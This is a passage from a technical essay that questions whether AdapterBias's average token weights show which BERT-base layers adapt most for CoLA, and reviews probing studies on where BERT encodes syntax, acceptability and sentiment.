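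Researchers could check how much this matters by using a trained AdapterBias model to compute the average token weight separately for each kind of sentence. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2019), in *CoLA*, released the necessary labels for each validation sentence along with the corpus. If the ninth layer stood out just as much for violations of meaning, or for simple correct sentences such as "John owns the book", syntax would be a poor explanation for the peak. A difference between the groups would be harder to interpret, because the labels record which features a sentence has but, as Warstadt and Bowman caution, don't identify which one makes it unacceptable.

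## Does the average token weight measure how far a layer moves?

Even exact values for the layer plot wouldn't establish which layer shifts its tokens furthest. Fu and colleagues use the average token weight to gauge "the shifting amount" in each layer, but the shift is the token weight multiplied by the shift vector v. Its length is

‖αᵢv‖ = |αᵢ| × ‖v‖

where ‖v‖, the norm or length of v, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the earlier toy example, v was (1, 0, −1, 2), which has a length of about 2.4, so the shift to *yourself*, with a weight of 2, was about 4.9 long. The plot shows only |α|. Since every layer has its own v, a layer can combine small token weights with long shifts.

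### The same model can give different plots

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Layer | Average token weight | Length of v | Average shift length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 12, rescaled | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

A plot of token weights would put layer 9 first, although layer 12 shifts its tokens 50% further. The last row is the same layer 12 written differently. Multiplying w and c, the parameters of the linear function, by 3 makes every token weight three times as large. Dividing v by 3 then cancels this exactly, because

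(kα) × (v / k) = αv

for any non-zero number k. Every shift stays the same, and so does every answer the model gives, but layer 12 now comes first in the plot. Since k can differ from layer to layer, the same trained model could produce a plot with its layers in any order. The ninth-layer peak for CoLA therefore depends partly on how training happened to divide each shift between α and v.

A similar problem arose in research on BERT's attention step, which also multiplies vectors by weights. Earlier studies had found large attention weights on separator tokens and punctuation. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths of the weighted vectors in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. The vectors for these tokens were so short that they contributed little despite their large weights. For separators, the correlation between attention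 weight and vector length was −0.69. AdapterBias may not behave the same way, but in BERT's attention step the weights alone were a misleading measure of how much these tokens contributed.

### What happens when the layers share v?

Fu and colleagues also trained versions of AdapterBias in which all twelve layers of BERT-base share one shift vector, one linear function or both.

| Version | Trained parameters | CoLA | MNLI (same genres) | Average |
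|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 64.5K | 51.6 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| Shared linear function | 30.7K | 50.4 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
| Shared v | 56.1K | 50.1 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| Both shared | 22.3K | 46.8 | 77.7 | 76.0 |

Sharing v across layers removes only 8,400 parameters but lowers the average score by 1.8 points, while sharing the linear function removes 33,800 and lowers it by 0.6. The paper concludes that the linear function captures general information about the task and that v learns information specific to each layer. If so, the plot leaves out v, the more layer-specific part of the method.

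This doesn't show that the lengths of v differ, since the layers may only need vectors that point in different directions. The two versions also differ least on CoLA, where they score 50.1 and 50.4, a negligible gap given that each score is the best of three seeds.

The version with a shared v could give a fairer comparison between layers. All its layers have the same ‖v‖, so its average token weights are proportional to its average shift lengths. It also scores only 1.5 points below the full method on CoLA. If its token weights also peaked at the ninth layer, the missing lengths would matter much less. Fu and colleagues don't report its weights by layer.

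### How much could the lengths of v differ?

One point in the plot's favour is that all twelve shift vectors train together, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate. If they also start at similar lengths, their final lengths may not differ much.

The gradient formulas given earlier support this. Together with the corresponding formulas for w and c, they imply that

w · ∂E/∂w + c × ∂E/∂c = v · ∂E/∂v = Σᵢ αᵢ(v · gᵢ)

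Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, ‖w‖² + c² and ‖v‖² would therefore change by the same amount. If both started near zero, they would stay nearly equal, and a layer with a long v would also have large parameters in its linear function. Its token weights would then tend to be large, so the plot would often put the layers in the right order, though it would understate the differences between them. The order could still be wrong if h, the 3,072 numbers from which the linear function computes α, is much larger at some layers than others.

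But Fu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so this equality doesn't hold exactly. AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. On CoLA, training took about 5,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so each number in v could move by up to about 5. If all 768 numbers moved that far, v would have a length of nearly 150. Real shift vectors are probably much shorter, because the gradients change direction during training, but this limit is far too loose to rule out the threefold difference in the invented example.

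The starting values also matter. The AdapterBias paper doesn't give them, though its code is public. v and the linear function can't both start at zero, because all their gradients would then be zero and neither would ever change. A natural choice is to start v at zero and w at small random values. The plot would then show non-zero bars before any training, even though every shift would have length zero, and the bars would tend to be higher at layers where h is larger. This can't explain everything in the published plot, since Fu and colleagues found considerable differences between tasks, but part of each bar could be left over from the starting values.

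Houlsby and colleagues varied the size of the random starting weights in their own adapters and found little effect on performance as long as the weights' standard deviation was 0.01 or less. We therefore can't infer the starting values from good benchmark scores.

### What layer normalisation does to the shift

The length of the shift is still not the distance that the token's representation moves, because layer normalisation comes after the addition. Let uᵢ be token i's vector just before the shift, which is the sum of x′ᵢ and the feed-forward output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, derived an exact formula for what one part of a sum contributes after layer normalisation. Applied to the shift, it gives

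contribution of the shift = γ × αᵢ(v − mean of v) / sᵢ

where γ is the learned gain and sᵢ is the standard deviation of the numbers in uᵢ + αᵢv. The shift also changes sᵢ, which rescales the rest of the vector. The next table shows the results for some small vectors, leaving out the gain and offset.

| Vector before the shift | Shift | Length of shift | Distance moved after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
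| (1, 3, 5, 7) | (2, 0, −2, 4) | 4.9 | 1.34 |
| (10, 30, 50, 70) | (2, 0, −2, 4) | 4.9 | 0.19 |
| (1, 3, 5, 7) | (−3, −1, 1, 3) | 4.5 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 5, 7) | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6.0 | 0 |

The first row is the shift to *yourself* from the earlier example. In the second row, the same shift moves a vector ten times as large only a seventh as far. In the third row, the shift only stretches the existing pattern of numbers, and layer normalisation undoes the stretch. In the last row, the longest shift in the table has no effect because it adds the same amount to every number.

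In BERT, the shift is added to two other vectors. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in most layers of BERT-base, x′ is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. The imbalance is smaller at layers 10 and 11. A shift of a given length may therefore matter more at some layers than at others.

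The gain in the second layer normalisation adds another difference. The same study found that the feed-forward output has unusually large values at a few of its 768 positions, and that the gain tends to be small at those positions. If v were long mainly because of large values there, the gain would remove much of its length.

The token weights also don't reflect changes to the trained gain and offset, and ValizadehAslani and Liang's results suggest that these changes are important and uneven across layers. When they fully fine-tuned BERT-large, the second layer normalisation had the largest average change per parameter of any component for most GLUE tasks. Fisher information, which estimates how strongly small changes to a parameter would affect the model's predictions, was higher in the layer normalisations of the final layers than in those of the first layers, and higher for offsets than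 for gains. If AdapterBias follows the same pattern, a plot of token weights would understate adaptation most in the upper layers.

### Better measures

One better measure divides the length of the shift by the length of the vector it is added to. Since layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector, it makes sense to do that first:

R(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ |αᵢ| × ‖v − mean of v‖ / ‖uᵢ − mean of uᵢ‖

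For the four rows of the last table, this ratio is 1, 0.1, 1 and 0. It accounts for the size of the vector and is unaffected by a uniform shift, but it doesn't measure direction, so the stretch in the third row has the same value as the shift in the first.

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a token's representation comes from other tokens during BERT-base's attention step. From attention weights alone, they put the share at 97% on average. When they also included vector lengths, the residual addition and layer normalisation, it fell to 19%.

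A second measure compares the layer's output with and without the shift:

D(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖LN(uᵢ + αᵢv) − LN(uᵢ)‖

This is the distance in the last column of the table, except that it includes the trained gain. To also capture the effects of training the gain and offset, researchers could feed the same input to the adapted and original layers and measure the distance between their outputs. They would also need to report [CLS] separately at layer 12, because shifts to other tokens there can't affect the answer.

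D treats movement in every direction as equally important, even though the later layers and the classifier may respond to some directions and ignore others. The third measure addresses this by removing one layer's shift from the trained model and recording how much the task score falls:

drop(ℓ) = score with all shifts − score without the shift at layer ℓ

All three measures use α and v only as a product, so multiplying one and dividing the other by the same number doesn't change them. R and D can be computed from just the trained model and some sentences, and measuring the drop takes only one extra evaluation per layer. Fu and colleagues don't report any of the three.

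Houlsby and colleagues ran the removal test on their larger adapters in BERT-base. Removing the adapters from any single layer lowered validation accuracy on CoLA or MNLI by at most 2%. Removing all of them cut accuracy to 69% on CoLA and 37% on MNLI, no better than always giving the most common answer. Adapters in the lower layers mattered less, and removing those in the first five layers barely affected MNLI accuracy.

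If AdapterBias is similar, the drop for a single layer will be hard to measure. On CoLA's 1,043 validation sentences, 2% is about 21 sentences, so the difference between layers 9 and 10 could easily be only a few sentences. Researchers would need several seeds, and they could also remove groups of neighbouring layers, as Houlsby and colleagues did, in case one layer can make up for the loss of another. Even a clear drop would show that the trained model depends on the shift, but would not by itself show that the layer encodes syntax.

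### Comparing one task with another

The missing lengths also make tasks hard to compare. AdapterBias trains a separate v for each task at each layer, so a higher bar for RTE than for CoLA at layer 11 doesn't mean RTE has the longer shift there. Even within one task, comparing bars across layers can be misleading if ‖v‖ varies between them.

Training settings could also make two profiles look alike, since RTE and MNLI shared a lower learning rate than CoLA and SST-2. A higher rate lets α and v move further from their starting values, which could change the balance between layers. The next table gives approximate numbers of training steps, calculated from the size of each dataset, the number of passes and the batch size of 32. The last column is the number of steps times the learning rate, a rough limit on how far one parameter can move if the rate stays constant.

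| Task | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Steps | Steps × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.001 | 20 | 5,300 | 5.3 |
| SST-2 | 0.001 | 10 | 20,900 | 21 |
| RTE | 0.0004 | 20 | 1,600 | 0.6 |
| MNLI | 0.0004 | 10 | 123,000 | 49 |

By this measure, RTE and MNLI had the least similar training of any pair in the table, with limits that differ by a factor of about 80. This makes it less likely that training settings alone explain their similar profiles. The learning rate could still have an effect, because the size of each step can matter independently of the number of steps.

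When Ben-Zaken and colleagues tuned BitFit on BERT-base, the best learning rate was 0.001 for RTE and 0.0001 for MNLI, so entailment tasks don't all need the same rate. They also found that the pattern of changes in the bias terms looked very similar across tasks, including RTE, CoLA and sentence similarity, so two tasks can have similar profiles without having similar objectives. The resemblance between RTE and MNLI is more informative in AdapterBias, where profiles generally differ between tasks.

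A direct check would be to retrain CoLA at a learning rate of 0.0004 and RTE at 0.001, using several seeds, and plot shift lengths as well as token weights. If CoLA still peaked at the ninth layer and RTE still had its largest shifts in the upper layers, the learning rate would probably not explain the difference between them.

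## Does probing also find syntax at the ninth layer?

Fu and colleagues explain CoLA's ninth-layer peak by citing a probing study in which that layer also stood out. Probing gives this explanation some support. In BERT-base, layer 9 is the best layer for detecting swapped words and for telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. But parse trees are easiest to read a few layers lower, and layer 9 is also best for some properties that have little to do with syntax.

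### Ten tasks at twelve layers

They cite *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019). Jawahar and colleagues probed the [CLS] vector at each layer of BERT-base for ten tasks and, as a control, did the same with an untrained BERT.

Bigram shift matters most here. In this task, the classifier detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "The keys the to cabinet are missing". The other two syntactic tasks are predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree and its top constituents (the sequence of phrases at the top of that tree). In the table, accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the layer where the trained model has its largest lead over the untrained one.

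| Task | Class | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Best layer | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Which words occur | surface | 24.9 | 63.5 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tree depth | syntax | 35.9 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Top constituents | syntax | 63.6 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 7 | 9 and 10 |
| Bigram shift | syntax | 50.3 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 9 | 9 |
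| Tense of main verb | semantics | 82.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Number of subject | semantics | 77.6 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 84.0 | 6 | 9 |
| Number of object | semantics | 76.7 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 78.7 | 7 | 1 |
| Replaced noun or verb | semantics | 49.9 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 12 | 12 |
| Swapped clauses | semantics | 53.9 | 71.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 9 | 9 |

Accuracy on bigram shift is highest at layer 9, but the curve looks more like a plateau than a peak. Accuracy climbs from 50.3%, which is chance, to 81.4% at layer 5, or 85% of the total rise. It reaches 87.0% at layer 9 and then stays between 86.4% and 86.8%. Layer 9 leads layer 11 by only 0.2 points, which is less than the chance variation in a single score. That variation would be about a third of a point even with 10,000 test sentences.

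Layer 9 is also no more syntactic than semantic in these results. Two of the tasks that Jawahar and colleagues class as semantic, tense and swapped clauses, also have their highest scores there. Layer 9 has the largest or joint largest lead over the untrained model on five of the ten tasks, three of them semantic. Its [CLS] vector seems to be rich in many kinds of information about a sentence. This can't fully explain the AdapterBias result. If layer 9 had large shifts just because it was generally informative, RTE and MNLI should peak there as well, but Fu and colleagues found the largest token weights for those two tasks in the upper layers as a group.

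### How much is the match worth?

The match at layer 9 is weaker evidence than it would be if only one of the twelve layers could have matched, because the three syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9. If CoLA's token weights had peaked at layer 6, tree depth would have matched instead. A layer picked at random would coincide with one of the three peaks a quarter of the time and fall within one layer of a peak half the time.

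In defence of Fu and colleagues, bigram shift is the natural task to compare with CoLA. Swapping two neighbouring words usually makes a sentence unacceptable, so a probe for bigram shift is close to a probe for one kind of unacceptability. Acceptable and unacceptable sentences both have a tree depth and top constituents. The comparison also depends only partly on which layer "ninth" refers to. Bigram shift accuracy is 86.7% at layer 10, almost the same as at layer 9, and 83.9% at layer 8, about three points lower.

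However, bigram shift doesn't require much syntax. A classifier could catch "the to" because those words rarely occur in that order, without any information about the rest of the sentence's structure. CoLA's errors are often harder to catch. In "He washed yourself", each pair of neighbouring words is fine, and the error only appears when you compare the object with the subject.

The two studies also measure different vectors. Jawahar and colleagues probed the [CLS] vector in pre-trained BERT, before any fine-tuning. The average token weight is taken over many tokens, and AdapterBias computes each weight from a vector that the shifts at lower layers have already changed.

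### Subject-verb agreement

Jawahar and colleagues also probed for subject-verb agreement, which is closer to what CoLA tests. They masked the verb and trained a classifier on its vector to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The sentences varied in how many attractors they had. An attractor is a noun between the subject and verb that is singular when the subject is plural, or vice versa. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", *cabinet* is an attractor.

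| Layer | No attractors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 63.1 | 43.7 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 7 | 95.5 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| 10 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 51.5 | 43.3 | 41.6 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 46.4 |

Layer 8 scores highest with up to two attractors, and layer 9 with three or four. Jawahar and colleagues point out only layer 8's advantage over layer 7, but the figures for layer 9 arguably support Fu and colleagues better than bigram shift does, because agreement depends on sentence structure and the scores are clearly lower before layer 8 and after layer 9.

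The scores are poor in absolute terms. Random guessing between singular and plural would be right half the time, so a score of 20% means the attractors systematically misled the classifier. With four attractors, even layer 9 does no better than random guessing. The low scores may be partly due to the probe, since BERT itself does well on similar sentences. *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports a test with one noun between subject and verb, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in 984 of 1,000 cases.

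### Phrases and parse trees

Other syntactic information is easiest to read well below layer 9. Jawahar and colleagues took 3,000 phrases labeled by type, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, plus 500 spans that were not phrases. They grouped the spans' vectors into ten clusters without using the labels. The match between clusters and phrase types, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.38 at layer 1 and 0.17 at layer 9.

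A parse tree covers the whole sentence, unlike a phrase's type, which is local. Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested for trees in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* using the distance between two words, measured as the number of links between them in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, has the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". *Store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree, while *chef* is only one link away from *was*.

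The structural probe is a matrix B, which the researchers train so that squared distances between transformed word vectors match distances in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ tree distance between words i and j

They then build a tree for a new sentence by linking all its words so that the total predicted distance is smallest, and count how many links are correct. For BERT-base, Hewitt and Manning report 79.8% at layer 7. Linking each word to the next one gives 48.9%, and a probe on a network with random weights gives 59.8%. Since the random network's vectors contain the words and their context but no learned grammar, the 20-point gap suggests that the trained model supplies much of the structure.

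*Derivational Probing* used the same kind of probe, with five seeds, to follow different parts of the tree through BERT. The links inside short phrases, such as those between the words of a subject, became readable in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. Overall accuracy levelled off around the middle layers. In one sentence that BERT-base handled correctly, the probe connected the subject and verb at about layer 5. In one that it got wrong, the probe connected them too early, before the subject's own phrase was complete. BERT-base failed on only 16 of the 1,000 pairs, so the evidence relating timing to errors comes from few cases.

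*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) also has its best results below layer 9. These constructions are sentence patterns with their own meaning, such as the one in "He elbowed his way through the crowd". Sentences with different constructions formed the most distinct groups at layers 3 to 7. This is relevant to CoLA, which includes many examples of which verbs fit which patterns.

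But the layer where a tree is easiest to read isn't necessarily the layer where an error is easiest to detect. The blog post describes giving the structural probe, applied to BERT-large, a sentence with a singular subject and a plural verb. The probe still placed the two words close together, much as it did when they agreed. The tree is nearly the same in both versions, so finding it doesn't show which is acceptable.

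Evidence from many models supports this distinction. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with an acceptable sentence and a slightly altered, unacceptable version. Models whose syntax trees the probes recovered more accurately weren't reliably better at preferring the acceptable sentence. With the structural probe, tree accuracy explained about 5% of the differences between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

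The exception was agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its subject (the rule that "He washed yourself" breaks), where tree accuracy explained 27% of the differences. But Agarwal and colleagues treat this correlation with caution, because a control probe they had trained on word meanings rather than syntax could predict results on another of BLiMP's grammatical tests. Parse-tree accuracy is therefore weak evidence for or against Fu and colleagues, whether it peaks at layer 7, as it did, or at layer 9.

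### Detecting unacceptable sentences

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, came closer to testing acceptability itself. They didn't train a classifier on labelled errors. Instead, they ran 1,000 ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus through BERT-base and recorded the token vectors at each layer. They summarised each layer's vectors with a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. A token in a new sentence then gets a surprisal score:

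surprisal = −log p(h) = d² / 2 + constant

Here d is the distance of the token's vector h from the average vector, scaled by how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. In one dimension, a value three standard deviations from the mean has a surprisal 4.5 higher than a value at the mean. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and the method gets a BLiMP pair right if the unacceptable sentence has the higher total.

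For BERT, this worked best at layer 9. This is the strongest probing evidence for Fu and colleagues' explanation, because the test is about acceptability and uses no trained classifier that could have learned the task on its own. Li and colleagues count the input vectors as layer 0, so their layer 9 is the ninth of the twelve stacked layers. However, they show the curve only in a plot and don't report how much better layer 9 did than the neighbouring layers.

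They also tested different kinds of error with sentence pairs from BLiMP and from psychology experiments. The next table gives BERT's accuracy with the layer-9 surprisal scores and with its normal word predictions, which come from the top of the model. Each example is the faulty sentence from a pair, and guessing would score 50%.

| Error | Example | Surprisal at layer 9 | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
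| Word form | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla." | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Word form | "Craig explored that grocery stores." | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Meaning | "Amanda was respected by some picture." | 64.4% | 78.7% |
| Meaning | "The cats won't bake the food that Mary gives them." | 68.1% | 95.7% |
| Meaning | "The plane sailed through the air and laughed on the runway." | 52.8% | 100% |
| World knowledge | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime." | 47.0% | 92.4% |

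At layer 9, errors of word form push the vectors away from their normal range, while errors of meaning have little or no effect. Li and colleagues chose this layer for its overall BLiMP score, but that choice doesn't fully explain the result. They report that in BERT, the Gaussian method is sensitive only to errors of word form, not to the other two kinds. If AdapterBias makes its largest CoLA shifts at layer 9 because errors are easiest to detect there, those errors are probably grammatical.

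The method is a limited test of what a layer encodes. The word-prediction scores show that BERT has information about many errors of meaning, which a Gaussian distribution can miss. The best layer also depends on the model. It was layer 11 for RoBERTa and layer 6 for XLNet, two related models with twelve layers each. Layer 9 may be where acceptability stands out in BERT-base, but having twelve layers does not by itself lead a model to encode syntax there.

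### Does BERT go from surface to syntax to meaning?

The claim that a middle or upper-middle layer handles syntax is often part of a broader claim about what each layer encodes. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, comparing BERT to older language software that labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out its meaning.

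Tenney and colleagues gave their probes access to several layers at once. The probe's input for token i is a weighted sum of that token's vectors:

hᵢ = γ Σ_ℓ s(ℓ) hᵢ(ℓ), where s(ℓ) = exp(a(ℓ)) / Σ_k exp(a(k))

Training determines the overall scale γ and the numbers a(ℓ), and the formula for s turns the a(ℓ) into layer weights that add up to 1. The centre of gravity, Σ_ℓ ℓ × s(ℓ), is the weighted average of the layer numbers.

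They also measured how much each layer adds. They trained one probe on the input vectors alone, another that could also use layer 1, another with layers 1 and 2, and so on. The gain from layer ℓ and the resulting "expected layer" are

Δ(ℓ) = score(ℓ) − score(ℓ − 1)

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ_ℓ Δ(ℓ)

Suppose a probe of a three-layer model scores 60 with only the input vectors, then 80, 88 and 90 as we add each layer in turn. The gains are 20, 8 and 2, so the expected layer is (20 + 16 + 6) / 30 = 1.4.

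In BERT-large, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The layer weights were mostly between layers 9 and 20 of 24. BERT-base had the same general order, and if the pattern scales with depth, that range would be roughly layers 5 to 10, which includes the ninth layer but doesn't single it out.

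The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base first labelled *toronto* as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested both sets of results statistically and found the evidence for the order inconclusive. For the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, they numbered the classes 1 for surface, 2 for syntax and 3 for semantics, then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between these numbers and each task's best layer. This correlation compares tasks in pairs and ranges from −1, if the task in the higher-numbered class always peaks at a lower layer, to 1, if it always peaks at a higher layer.

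The correlation was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The accuracy table shows why the second figure is low. Among the 15 possible pairs of a syntactic task and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight, at a lower layer in three and at the same layer in four.

Because neighbouring layers often score almost equally, Niu and colleagues also assigned each task to a different layer, choosing the arrangement with the highest combined accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them. In that arrangement, bigram shift moves to layer 11, where its accuracy is 0.2 points lower, and subject number is assigned to layer 9.

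The result depends on which tasks count as semantic. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and the number of the subject and object are arguably matters of syntax or word form. If we move those three tasks into the syntactic class, the correlation without the surface tasks rises from 0.27 to 0.60. That leaves only two semantic tasks, too few to establish an order, but part of the apparent overlap between syntax and semantics comes from how the tasks are labelled. The change also makes layer 9 look somewhat more syntactic, since tense would count as evidence of syntax there.

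Their criticism of Tenney and colleagues concerns the expected layer. This is 12.5 if a task's gains are equal across all 24 layers of BERT-large, and much lower if most of the gains come in the first few. A task can therefore have a high expected layer because its information is spread across the layers rather than concentrated near the top. This matters for the semantic tasks, which Tenney and colleagues had noted were the most spread out. For every task, the largest single gain came in the first four layers. The expected layer correlated strongly with the supposed order of tasks (0.93), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (0.32).

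### How stable is the layer for bigram shift?

Niu and colleagues also built a probe, GridLoc, which can use every token at every layer of BERT-base. It learns how much weight to give each token within a layer and then each layer, and both sets of weights can vary by sentence. They trained it with 20 seeds on each of the ten tasks and recorded it after each of 30 passes over the data. The rank correlation between layer and task class was 0.503 overall and 0.134 without the surface tasks, much as before.

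For bigram shift, the layer with the highest weight varied widely across sentences, with a standard deviation of 1.95 layers. Only tense had a larger standard deviation, at 2.36, while tree depth had one of 0.58. The variation for bigram shift also depended on the seed. With one seed, the standard deviation was 2.16 and layer 12 had the highest weight for a cluster of sentences. With another seed, it was 0.78 and the cluster was absent.

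This fits the plateau that Jawahar and colleagues found. When layers 9 to 12 are almost equally useful, small random differences in training can determine which one a probe relies on. The same may be true of AdapterBias on CoLA, in which case its largest shift could move from layer 9 to layer 11 with a different seed.

The tokens that GridLoc relied on were much more consistent than the layers. For bigram shift, it gave the most weight to the swapped words, usually at every layer. For tense, it gave the most weight to the verb, and for subject number, to the subject noun. So it may be easier to establish which words matter to a task than which layer does. The same could hold for AdapterBias, whose word clouds showed sensible words.

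GridLoc and the layer weights of Tenney and colleagues have the same weakness as the average token weight, since they leave out the vectors that the weights multiply. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that treating attention weights as a measure of importance is controversial, but argue that the weights have generally been good indicators.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A more general objection to probing is that a classifier with enough training data may learn a task from almost any representation that identifies the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with control tasks, the random-label comparison mentioned earlier. For a part-of-speech probe, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45, so that *cabinet* might always be a "verb" and *keys* always a "preposition". They then defined

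selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The tests used ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5, so most of its accuracy on the real task could have come from memorisation.

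Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may seem better only because individual words are easier to identify there. But when they used a simple probe to predict which word each word depends on, the first layer had higher accuracy and marginally higher selectivity.

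Memorising words is an unlikely explanation for the bigram shift results. A sentence contains the same words before and after a swap, so a list of its words doesn't show whether two were swapped. The untrained BERT at layer 9 scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for the agreement and parse-tree results, although the comparison with a random network partly addresses this concern for parse trees.

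*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that representations can't contribute to success on random labels. One probe in the paper scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its part-of-speech accuracy. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a standard check on probes.

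Another objection, which Niu and colleagues discuss, is that BERT's layers can't add information about a sentence, because they compute everything from the input, so in that sense no layer has more syntax than the raw text. Defenders of probing reply that what matters is how easily a simple classifier can extract the information. That does change from layer to layer, and it could also matter for AdapterBias, whose token weight is a linear function of a layer's internal numbers. But as the blog post on structural probes points out, a probe can only show whether a model encodes something in a form that that probe can extract.

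### Syntax and layers in recent work

Many researchers still take it as settled that surface features, syntax and semantics appear in that order through the layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) presents this order as established for early models such as BERT. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) relies on it to choose BERT's layer 8 for study, as the point where the model shifts from structure to meaning. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) supports the order with new evidence from the geometry of token vectors, without training a probe.

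Results from newer encoders, models that read a whole sentence at once as BERT does, give little reason to expect syntax at the same relative depth in every encoder. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) measured the number of independent directions in which the vectors for each part of speech vary at each layer. In ModernBERT, this number peaked for function words such as *the* and *of* over a broad range of middle layers, before it peaked for nouns and verbs. In a large RoBERTa-based model, the number for determiners and pronouns fell through the first half of the layers, then peaked at layer 13 along with the number for other words. The study concerns parts of speech rather than acceptability.

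*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in language models, and 30% of the results it covers are for BERT alone. Only 19% of the papers used interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on its behaviour. Most of the evidence on layers and syntax therefore shows where information is readable rather than where a model uses it.

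## Where do sentiment and entailment cues appear in BERT?

Layer 9 stands out for sentiment and entailment as well as grammar. In BERT-base, sentiment becomes readable at about layer 9, and in a causal test of a model fine-tuned for entailment, layer 9 gave the best results of the three layers tried. AdapterBias locates these tasks only roughly, in the upper layers for RTE and MNLI and perhaps in layer 12 for SST-2. But much of what a model needs for SST-2 and MNLI is available in far lower layers, some of it in single words.

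### A probe for sentiment

None of the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues probed involves sentiment. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) probed BERT-base for both sentiment and syntax. For sentiment, they used Movie Review, a dataset of film-review sentences much like SST-2, with 8,528 training and 1,067 test sentences, half of them positive.

Their probe uses the vector of every word in the sentence. Two learned matrices turn word i's vector into a point qᵢ inside a ball, and two further points, c₊ and c₋, stand for positive and negative sentiment. The probe labels the sentence positive if

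Σᵢ [d(qᵢ, c₋) − d(qᵢ, c₊)] > 0

where d is the distance between two points. A word that lies much closer to c₊ than to c₋ adds a lot to the sum, and a neutral word adds almost nothing. Training uses only the label of the whole sentence, so the probe has to work out for itself which words are positive.

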